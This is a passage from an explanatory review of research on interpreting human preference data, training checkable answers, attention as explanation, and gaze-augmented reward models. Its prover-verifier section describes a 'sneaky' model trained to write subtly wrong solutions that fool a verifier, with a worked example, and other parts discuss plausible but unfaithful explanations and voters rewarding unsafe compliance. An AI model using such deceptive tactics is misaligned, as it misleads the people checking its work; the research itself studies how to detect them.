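It first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a list of differences that a person can't interpret. A small network called a sparse autoencoder makes these differences readable. It converts the 1,536 numbers into 32, sets all but about four of them to zero, and approximately reconstructs the list of differences from the rest. Because so few numbers are active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable difference,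 such as the use of emoji. Its sign shows which response has more of that feature.

A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes in a few words how the responses differ. To test the description, another model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits it better. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, descriptions passed for 19.6 of the 32 features. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of condensing data, only 4.9 passed. Even with the autoencoder, the average correlation was 0.33, so the researchers recommend reading examples as well as descriptions.

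The last step estimates how each feature affects the judges' choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here z_j is the value of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β_j is the feature's effect at equal length. In the Community Alignment dataset, β was −0.37 for writing in paragraphs instead of lists, so an increase of one standard deviation in this feature multiplied a response's odds of winning by exp(−0.37), or 0.69. This is an average effect, and an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

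### How much a few features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The results are therefore better evidence of judges' tastes than of how often judges reward false statements.

To see how much the features captured, the researchers compared them with a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same choices. They scored both by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Across the five datasets in the main comparison, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features recovered an average of 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, but the share varied widely.

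| Dataset | AUC, 32 features | AUC, reward model | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| hh-rlhf | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

A developer who read every feature description for hh-rlhf would still miss most of what the reward model had learned. The features come only from the responses, so some of the missing information may be in the prompts.

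The features also overlapped with the reasons annotators gave. For 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, a language model checked whether any of a pair's four active features matched the annotator's written explanation. At least one did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random.

### What the judges liked

The table shows how much a response's predicted win rate changed when it had a given feature, with length held constant.

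| Dataset | What the response does | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
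| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

In the last result, annotators may have objected to irrelevant mentions of environmentalism rather than to environmentalism itself. In the examples, users asked for help with things like formal outfits or building a website, and the rejected response brought up sustainability unprompted. A reward model might still learn to penalize the subject everywhere, including where it is relevant. Similarly, the penalty for uncertainty in hh-rlhf could teach a model to sound more certain than is justified.

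These correlations don't show that headings or slang won votes, but a reward model can still learn them. Flippant jokes went with a higher win rate on Reddit and LMArena but a lower one in hh-rlhf, so developers who combine these datasets may be training on conflicting preferences.

A dataset can only reveal preferences about qualities that differ between its responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the topic. Community Alignment prompted one model for four responses expressing different values, and these responses differed more in content. Developers can check whether responses differ in the qualities they care about before paying for judgements.

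An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), has a language model read preference pairs and propose the principles behind them. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, using each method's ten most important features on each of five datasets, or 50 features per method. Of these, 43 from their method and 28 from the earlier one significantly predicted judges' choices. The earlier method produced broader principles and missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses.

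### Relabelling the unsafe choices

In many LMArena pairs where one response refused, the request was harmful and the other response complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. The researchers took up to 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a new reward model.

On a safety test where guessing scores 25%, the reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%. After 1,000 swaps, a new reward model scored 46.2%, with no significant loss on other skills such as mathematics and following instructions. It still failed more than half of the test, and the researchers didn't use it to train a policy, so the effect on a chat assistant is unknown. The swaps also replaced the voters' judgement with the researchers' own, but the features are readable, so other people can see that decision and argue with it.

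The researchers also checked a related finding, that LMArena users preferred responses with sexual content. The preference remained after they removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused (8.8% of the dataset), so it wasn't just a dislike of refusals.

Relabelling also changes LMArena's public leaderboard, which ranks models using these votes. After the same 1,000 swaps, the Elo ratings (a scoring system borrowed from chess) of 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

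All of this describes the data, but a model may learn something else from them. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains probes on a fine-tuned model's activations to estimate what feedback an output would have received, then compares the estimates with the real feedback. Reward models also often give contradictory preferences. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to detect and reduce these contradictions.

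### Training answers that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with PPO to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible.

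Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained with a reward for correctness than with the starting model's, especially on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably. Such a reward can therefore make the remaining errors harder to find. In Wen and colleagues' study, the model's programs also became less readable after training.

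To keep solutions readable, the OpenAI team trained two models against each other. A small "verifier" learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the same pairwise loss as a reward model. A much larger "prover" writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do. The prover's reward is:

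$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer doesn't suit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

V′ is the verifier's score for the solution minus the average for the other solutions to that problem in the same role. Suppose a solution scores 0.8 above average. If it is correct, the helpful prover earns 0.8 and the sneaky prover loses 0.8. If it is wrong, the rewards are reversed. Either prover loses 1 point for an unconvincing solution. In the next round, a new verifier trains partly on these solutions, so it can learn to reject tricks that fooled the previous one.

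The tricks became subtler in later rounds. In an early round, one sneaky solution included a discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a later round, the problem was to work out how much Tom and Jerry would each pay for paint to cover 1,150 square feet, with each gallon covering 400 square feet. The sneaky solution added up the areas correctly but gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons, or $100 each, when the correct answer was three gallons, or $75 each.

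How well the training worked depended on the details of the game. When the researchers put more weight on whether the answer suited the role, the two kinds of solution quickly developed different styles. The verifier could then have learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. Training was unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a verifier of the same size didn't become harder to fool. Verifiers about 60 to 1,000 times smaller than the prover worked better.

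In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds, and by the end its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's. The helpful prover was also substantially more accurate than the starting model, but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

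The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot study of ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgements. The pilot also tested solutions from a prover rewarded only for its verifier score, much as ordinary preference training rewards a policy. People's accuracy at judging these solutions didn't change significantly from round to round.

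The method uses known answers instead of human preferences, and the researchers tested it only on simple mathematics. Their results show that developers can train a model to be easier to check, but not that preference feedback alone has this effect.

The researchers suspected they had overestimated the legibility tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and an explanation for the reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two. One model solves the problem and stays fixed, while a second learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. The rewritten solutions became more legible without losing accuracy, but nobody has yet measured how much this helps people.

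### Why people can't judge faithfulness

A rewritten solution may be easy to check even if it looks nothing like the process that produced the answer. That is fine for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but understanding why the model gave that answer requires a faithful explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement can't measure whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. People need an explanation because they don't know how the model reached its answer, so they can judge only whether the explanation is convincing. A model trained to imitate human explanations may therefore produce plausible text with no guarantee that it is faithful. In their example, a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and the worst case may be an explanation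 that convinces the judge but misreports the model's reasons.

Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

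### Is attention an explanation?

Many networks compute attention weights while they process text, and researchers often presented these weights as explanations. In the classifiers at the centre of the dispute, a recurrent network reads a text word by word, and the prediction depends on a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here h_t is the network's internal representation at word t, α_t is that word's attention weight, and θ holds the weights of the final layer. If "waste" has a large attention weight in a negative film review, that doesn't by itself show that the word made the prediction negative.

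Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this by comparing attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 when the two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. On film reviews, attention correlated at 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with the effect of removal. On posts about hockey or baseball, its correlation with the gradient was only about 0.1. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradient was about 0.65 on both datasets.

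In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace changed a model's attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Randomly shuffling that review's weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. They argue that two such different sets of weights can't both show which word was responsible for the prediction.

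This may happen because a recurrent network's representation of "was", unlike the simpler network's, can carry information from nearby words. The recurrent network may therefore respond to "waste" while giving the weight to "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. The network had learned its attention together with its other parts, but the test changed only the attention. The test also altered the weights for each text independently, without showing that a single trained network would produce them all. Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

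They first checked whether the networks needed attention at all, by giving every word the same weight. Performance hardly fell on the two news datasets. On one, the F1 score (a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1) went from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights on such a task reveals little about whether attention can explain predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the originals with attention maps as different as possible. These networks learned different maps, but less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the new maps were as useful as the originals, Wiegreffe and Pinter used both as fixed weights in a simple model that processed each word separately. The table gives this model's F1 scores.

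| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention maps weren't arbitrary, since they helped a different model on all four tasks. The alternative maps did much worse on three of the tasks and equally well on anaemia. This test shows that attention contains information about the task, but not that it faithfully explains the network's predictions, because a word can be useful for classifying a review without determining a particular network's prediction. The low correlation between attention and the effect of removing words is more direct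 evidence about faithfulness, and neither side disputes it.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to get faithful importance scores when other methods exist for that. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention maps improved people's trust in a model and reliance on it. They chose tasks where attention correlated well with importance, but still concluded that it didn't work as an explanation. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), did not expect the dispute to be settled soon.

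### Training the map to look human

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks with a second loss term that pushed attention away from the original map while the predictions stayed nearly the same. An auxiliary loss that pulls attention towards a human map uses much the same mechanism in the opposite direction. It may teach a network to rely on the parts that people marked, but the risk is that it may change the map and leave the network's decisions much as they were.

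Either way, training on human maps makes a human-looking map weaker evidence that a network relies on sensible features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without such training 80% of networks that rely on sensible features have human-looking maps, compared with 10% of networks that rely on irrelevant ones. If we start with even odds, seeing a human-looking map raises the probability that a network relies on sensible features to 89%. If training on human maps changed the 80% and 10% to 95% and 90%, seeing the map would raise the probability only to 51%. The same reasoning applies to the ClickMe network, whose maps came to resemble players' maps because the loss rewarded the resemblance, and to written explanations that developers train on people's preferences.

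### Removing what the map highlights

A map that highlights certain words as important makes a claim that researchers can test by removing them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two versions of this deletion test. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes without the highlighted parts, and sufficiency is how well the highlighted parts support the output alone. If p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, both can be written as differences:

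$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{whole input}) - p(\text{input without highlights})$$

$$\text{sufficiency gap} = p(\text{whole input}) - p(\text{highlights only})$$

A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap. The illustration below compares two maps for the same model and film review. Each highlights five words, and readers find map B more convincing.

| What the model reads | Probability of "negative", map A | Probability of "negative", map B |
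|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 95% | 95% |
| Review without the highlighted words | 45% | 92% |
| Highlighted words only | 90% | 60% |
| Review without five random words | 93% | 93% |

Map A identifies words that the model depends on. Removing map B's words has about the same effect as removing five random words, so map B is plausible but not faithful.

Deletion tests can also mislead. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", removing either one may change little even though the model uses both. A review with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output could change just because the text is strange. Removing random words for comparison helps measure that effect but doesn't eliminate it. The tests also treat each part's contribution as separate, which fails for phrases like "not good".

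Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies what the model does. They therefore recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful. For a network trained on human attention maps, researchers could run the deletion test before and after that training. If the network's maps look more human afterward but removing the highlighted parts changes its output no more than before, the training has made the maps more plausible without making them more faithful.

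## Do gaze and highlights improve models of human preference for text?

An attention map that doesn't explain a model's decisions might still help a reward model predict which of two answers people will prefer, or help a policy learn what a summary should mention. Researchers have tried both, using highlighted phrases, eye movements recorded from readers and, most often, eye movements predicted by a model.

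### Highlights and comparisons in one reward

For *Human-in-the-loop Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, Chen, Dodda and Yang (2022) collected both highlights and summary comparisons for 1,000 everyday conversations averaging 128 words. They trained two annotators and paid them $25 an hour for a total of about 82 hours. For each conversation, an annotator first highlighted three to eight pieces of text that would help someone write a summary, such as a speaker's intentions or the cause of an event. The annotator then compared three pairs of machine-written summaries on coherence, accuracy, coverage, conciseness and overall quality.

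The comparisons trained a reward model with one score for each of the five qualities, and the researchers added these scores together. The highlights needed no learned reward model. Chen and colleagues converted the summary and each part of the conversation into embeddings and calculated

$$r_{\text{highlights}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(s, M_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(s, N_j)$$

Here s is the summary, the M's are the highlighted pieces and the N's are the sentences without highlights. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose a conversation has two highlights and two other sentences. A summary with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 to the highlights and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other sentences scores 1.2. A summary that misses the second highlight and repeats some small talk, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the highlights and 0.6 and 0.1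 to the other sentences, scores 0.3.

The researchers trained a supervised summariser further with PPO. The reward was the highlight score plus 1.5 times the comparison score, minus a KL penalty. They also trained versions with each kind of feedback alone, and one with highlights and comparisons generated by simple automatic rules. The table gives ROUGE scores for shared words and for the longest shared sequence.

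| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47.28 | 44.83 |
| Then comparisons | 47.54 | 45.38 |
| Then highlights | 47.88 | 45.87 |
| Then both | 48.29 | 46.23 |
| Then automatic substitutes for both | 46.38 | 45.08 |

Highlights helped a little more than comparisons, and combining the two helped most. But the gains were small, and ROUGE matched human judgements on only 55.3% of pairs in this study. ROUGE may also be biased towards the highlights. The annotators' highlights resembled the reference summaries that ROUGE scores against, so a policy that learns to match the highlights will also tend to produce text closer to those references.

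Online workers preferred the policy trained on both kinds of feedback to the supervised model in 82% of 200 conversations. They didn't judge the versions trained on one kind alone, so we can't tell how much of that preference came from the highlights.

Annotation quality mattered here too. With feedback on 400 conversations, the policy's ROUGE-1 score was 47.6 when the annotators had completed the full training and 46.3 when they hadn't. The policy scored 46.4 with the automatic substitutes, so feedback from the less trained annotators was no better than simple rules.

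The highlights record what matters in the conversation, not why an annotator preferred one summary. They also covered nearly half the words, while a summary has to be much more selective. The cosine score is a weak check on accuracy because embeddings capture the topic of a sentence better than its exact claim. A summary in which Ann promises to call Bob would probably score about the same as one in which Bob promises to call Ann.

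The highlight reward also works only for conversations that people have highlighted, whereas a reward model can score summaries of new ones. When Chen and colleagues trained a policy on messenger chats, a second dataset, they used only the reward model trained on comparisons, and ROUGE-1 rose from 53.1 to 53.8.

### Adding predicted reading times to a reward model

Judges have to read the answers anyway, so recording their eyes could add information without adding work. But eye-tracking equipment is expensive, and most preference datasets have no gaze data. GazeReward, the method that Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Seeing Eye to AI*, uses synthetic gaze instead. It has four steps:

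1. A prediction model takes the prompt and the answer and estimates how people would read each token. The researchers tried two such models. One predicts only the total reading time. The other also predicts the number of fixations (pauses of the eyes), the length of the first one, the share of readers who look at the word at all, and how long readers take to move past it.
2. A small network converts these numbers into a vector of the same size as the ones the reward model uses to represent tokens.
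3. The method either places the gaze vectors in front of the text or adds each one to the vector of its token.
4. The reward model processes the combined input and produces a single score, and training lowers the usual pairwise loss.

The researchers trained reward models on about 6,000 pairs of answers from either OASST1, a crowdsourced collection of conversations, or HelpSteer2, which rates answers for helpfulness. They also tested the OASST1 models on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. The table shows reward-model agreement (%) without gaze and with the best version of gaze.

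| Test set | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 65.9 → 70.2 | 65.5 → 71.5 | 66.3 → 71.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 54.7 → 62.3 | 53.3 → 62.4 | 54.1 → 58.7 |
| RewardBench | 46.9 → 58.4 | 50.9 → 58.5 | 41.2 → 60.5 |

Picking the best version somewhat overstates the benefit of gaze, but even the weakest version beat the model without gaze in every case. The weak baselines are a larger problem. On RewardBench, two of the three text-only models did worse than guessing, and on HelpSteer2 all three were only a few points better than guessing. The paper reports a gain of almost 47% for Mistral on RewardBench, which is the relative increase from 41.2% to 60.5%. We can't infer much about the benefit for a good model from a large improvement on one that had learned so little.

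The OASST1 result is more convincing, because the text-only models there clearly beat chance. The gain was about five points, or roughly 20 of the 416 test pairs. In the 2020 summarisation project, gaining five points by adding data alone would have taken more than twenty times as many comparisons. Either predicted gaze is very valuable, or the OASST1 text-only models performed far below what their training data allowed.

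### Spreading the reading time over nearby words

GazeReward assigns each reading time to a single token, but people take in more than the word they are looking at. When reading from left to right, they see useful detail about 3–4 letters to the left of that point and 14–15 letters to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), a team at the Korean university KAIST, built this into the method in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. They share out the predicted reading time t of each token j among its neighbours i with a lopsided bell curve:

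$$g_i = \sum_{j} t_j \, \frac{k_{j \to i}}{\sum_{i'} k_{j \to i'}}, \qquad k_{j \to i} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width σ has one value for tokens to the left of j and another for j itself and tokens to the right. Training adjusts both widths along with the reward model. In one setting the widths averaged 0.80 tokens on the left and 3.47 on the right. With those values, about 19% of the reading time for a token in the middle of a long text stays on that token, 9% moves to earlier tokens and 72% moves to later ones.

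Lee and colleagues trained each version six times with different random seeds. The table shows each version's average agreement with the labels and the standard deviation over the six runs.

| Dataset and base model | Where the gaze vectors go | Original GazeReward | With spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct | In front of the text | 68.4 ± 3.9 | 74.7 ± 1.6 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B | In front of the text | 69.2 ± 4.9 | 74.8 ± 1.3 |
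| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Added to each token | 70.3 ± 1.3 | 71.9 ± 1.2 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B | Added to each token | 69.3 ± 0.8 | 71.2 ± 1.2 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | In front of the text | 59.5 ± 3.7 | 62.6 ± 1.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | In front of the text | 65.7 ± 2.1 | 74.2 ± 0.5 |

The large gain in the first row is uncertain because the original method's results varied by 3.9 points from seed to seed. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 2 to 10 points. Spreading probably helped, but perhaps by much less than the average gain. In the third row, where the original method was more stable, the gain was only 1.6 points, and the lower end of the interval is about zero.

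Some of the larger gain may therefore come from avoiding bad training runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading stops one badly predicted reading time from having too much influence. This would help developers, but any kind of smoothing might have the same effect.

The results give little evidence that the curve has to resemble human vision. A symmetric curve reached 74.2% agreement, compared with 74.8% for the lopsided curve and 71.5% for one fixed at roughly human proportions. On HelpSteer2, the learned curve was wider on the left than on the right. The study compared spreading with other versions of GazeReward but not with a reward model without gaze, so it doesn't show how much better the method is than such a model.

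### What predicted gaze can't add

The argument for recording attention was that a judge's gaze could hold information that the judge's choice leaves out. Synthetic gaze can't do this, because the prediction model calculates it from the same text that the reward model already receives. If x is the prompt with its two answers and f(x) is the predicted gaze, then

$$P(\text{judge prefers } A \mid x, f(x)) = P(\text{judge prefers } A \mid x)$$

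Suppose 73 of 100 judges prefer answer A. A model given only the text can do no better than always choose A, which is right 73% of the time. Predicted gaze is the same for all 100 judges, so it can't raise that limit. Gaze recorded from each judge might raise it, for example by showing that a judge never reached the sentence containing the error.

Predicted gaze can still help a reward model get closer to the limit. The prediction models were trained on real eye movements from other datasets, so their output may contain useful information about which words people find long, rare or surprising. A reward model might need far more than 6,000 comparisons to learn this from text alone. If this explains the benefit, the benefit should shrink with more comparisons and larger reward models. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues left testing both to future work.

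The KAIST results fit this account better than the idea that the method captures how judges read. Spreading brought its largest gain on UltraFeedback, where a language model supplied the preferences, so there were no human judges whose reading the method could have matched.

The content of the gaze may also matter less than the extra vectors and the small network that produces them. Researchers could test this by shuffling the reading times between examples and checking whether the reward model still improves. In image reasoning, *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) reports that shuffling recorded gaze in this way left accuracy almost unchanged, at 55.8% compared with 55.9%.

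### How people read chosen and rejected answers

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they judged chatbot answers from OASST1. All had at least a master's degree. For each prompt, they read and rated two answers in turn and then chose the better one. The researchers divided 360 prompts among eight groups of three people, and each person judged answers to 30 prompts.

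People spent more time per word on rejected answers than on chosen ones, and their eyes paused on the words more often. The average difference in reading time was about 0.20 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, people spent longer per word on the rejected answer in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Chosen answers had longer words, which normally take more time to read, so word length can't explain why people spent less time per word on them. But chosen answers also had more words, and people may skim long answers whether or not they like them.

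The comparison also used the original OASST1 ratings, not the eye-tracked readers' own judgments, to determine which answers counted as chosen or rejected. The result therefore suggests that people in general read weaker answers more slowly, but it doesn't show that a person's gaze reveals that person's own preference.

The researchers repeated the analysis with synthetic gaze from one of the prediction models in GazeReward. The difference in reading time shrank to 0.12 standard deviations. On a subset of 107 pairs where all three participants' annotations agreed, real gaze still differed significantly on every measure, but synthetic gaze didn't differ significantly on any. The researchers suggest training prediction models on gaze from people who are judging answers, because the existing models learned from ordinary reading. One of those models learned from just 800 sentences, averaging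 about 16 tokens each.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also compared the readers' gaze with the attention weights of language models, using each model's best-matching layer. Models that process text in both directions, such as BERT, matched gaze better than left-to-right models such as Llama. Reward models matched better when they received the prompt as well as the answer.

Training on human preferences didn't consistently make models' attention more like that of human readers. Attention in the base version of Llama 3.1 was generally closer to the readers' than attention in the instruction-tuned version or in a reward model built on Llama 3.1. A model can therefore get better at predicting preferences without its attention becoming more like a reader's.

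### Recording the judges themselves

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested a signal that synthetic gaze can't replace, gaze and mouse movements from the same person who gave the preference. Their participants, 59 online workers, asked chatbots about topics of their choice while a webcam estimated where they were looking and a website recorded their mouse movements. In 695 of the tasks, they compared two answers side by side.

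Reward models given only the text matched the workers' preferences about 55% of the time, perhaps because the answers came from strong models and rarely had obvious faults. A simple classifier that also used gaze and mouse data reached 64%. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs they tested on. Without that selection, the classifier reached 61%, which still suggests that gaze and mouse data contain information about preferences that the text doesn't.

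Mouse movements were at least as informative as gaze. With the selected features, agreement was 62.7% without gaze data and 60.9% without mouse data. Gaze mattered more for short answers. For long ones, people had to scroll with the mouse, which showed how far they had read.

People tended to read further into an answer they liked and to spend more time on it, but in the OASST-ETC study they tended to spend more time per word on answers they rejected. Both can be true, since someone may read a good answer to the end but stumble over the sentences of a bad one. Developers therefore can't assume that longer looking means approval.

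Behaviour can help predict a choice without showing that the choice is right, as with the tilted bars that Xing analysed. For example, a judge fooled by a confident wrong answer may read it to the end.

### Policies trained with gaze

Better agreement is only useful if it leads to a better policy. Chang and colleagues used their classifiers' predictions to train eight small language models with a version of DPO, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how much each source of preferences raised the average score above supervised fine-tuning.

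| Source of the preferences | Agreement with workers | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model using text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Classifier using gaze, without the mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Classifier using the mouse, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Classifier using both | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data raised agreement slightly but nearly halved the gain in the policy's score. The researchers suspect the classifier learned from noise in the webcam data. The drop is only about twice its standard error, so it could be partly chance. The workers' own stated preferences produced a gain of just 0.11, but the researchers trained on those with a version of DPO that didn't use confidence, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The method also needs people to read every new batch of answers, and it could encourage companies to track users' eyes without their consent.

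With synthetic gaze, no one has to read the new answers. In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) added it to the reward model and also used it to divide the single reward at the end of an output among its tokens. If the division followed predicted reading time, for instance, a word that takes 60% of the time would receive 60% of the reward. They report that training converged faster while performance stayed the same or improved slightly. Faster convergence saves computing, but these results aren't evidence that the policy's statements are more often true.

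Two other projects used gaze with DPO. *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking as feedback to control whether a model's text sounded positive or negative. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) added a gaze-based term to DPO and reports improvements in judging whether sentences are grammatical. Unlike general appeal, grammar has an agreed standard, but it doesn't measure whether a sentence is true.

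None of these projects reports a gain in factual accuracy or in resistance to over-optimisation as its main result. Chen and colleagues come closest to testing robustness. Their policy, trained on highlights and comparisons, scored 33.6 on ROUGE-1 when applied to the messenger chats without further training, compared with 31.7 for the supervised model. This is some evidence of transfer, but ROUGE-1 measures only word overlap, and the result doesn't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the comparisons.

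Synthetic gaze could make over-optimisation worse. The gaze predictor, like the reward model, may be unreliable on unfamiliar outputs, which would give the policy another source of error to exploit.

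## Should a model be trained to look where people look?

For text, recorded gaze and highlights have so far brought small or uncertain gains. Researchers working on images and robots have tested human attention more directly, and they disagree about how closely a model should follow it. A developer could train a model to imitate human attention, give it to the model as a hint, or leave it out.

### More accurate networks, less human maps

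The ClickMe experiments had shown that a network could classify photographs better after learning which parts people find important. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) asked whether networks become more human-like without such training, just by getting more accurate.

They compared 84 networks with the ClickMe maps. For each photograph, they used the input gradient to rank the pixels by their effect on the network's answer, then correlated this ranking with the players' map. They divided the result by the correlation between two halves of the players (0.66), so 100% again means human-level agreement.

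The network that best matched where people look scored only 38%. Among networks more accurate than that one, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate, classified 85.8% of photographs correctly and scored 22%, no better than BagNet33, which classified 63% correctly. Networks can evidently become more accurate without looking where people look. Fel and colleagues suspect some of the newer networks' accuracy comes from shortcuts in the ImageNet photographs.

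To bring the networks closer to people, they added an auxiliary loss that they call the neural harmoniser:

$$L = L_C + \lambda_1 \sum_i \left\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \right\| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

L_C is the classification loss, g is the network's gradient map, φ is the human map, and the last term is the usual penalty on large parameters. P_i shrinks a map to one of several resolutions, so the loss compares the maps in both broad regions and fine detail. The function z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the positive values. The loss therefore ignores areas where both maps are below average. Unlike the earlier ClickMe network, a harmonised network doesn't need a special attention module.

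A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, improved the most. Its match with the players rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Two older designs, VGG16 and ResNet50, improved in similar ways. A fourth, EfficientNetB0, matched people much better but was hardly more accurate.

Part of any match can come from a habit of looking at the middle of the picture. When Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into one and used it for every photograph, that average matched individual maps better than half of the 84 networks did. But many networks beat it, so it must have scored below 38%, and a habit of looking at the middle can't account for the transformer's 72.6%.

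Another experiment compared the networks' decisions with people's. Its 199 participants had 550 milliseconds to say whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. As more of the important pixels became visible, the harmonised networks' accuracy rose at a rate closer to people's, although the loss had not trained them to do this. This is better evidence of a changed strategy than the maps alone, because a loss can change the maps without changing what a network relies on.

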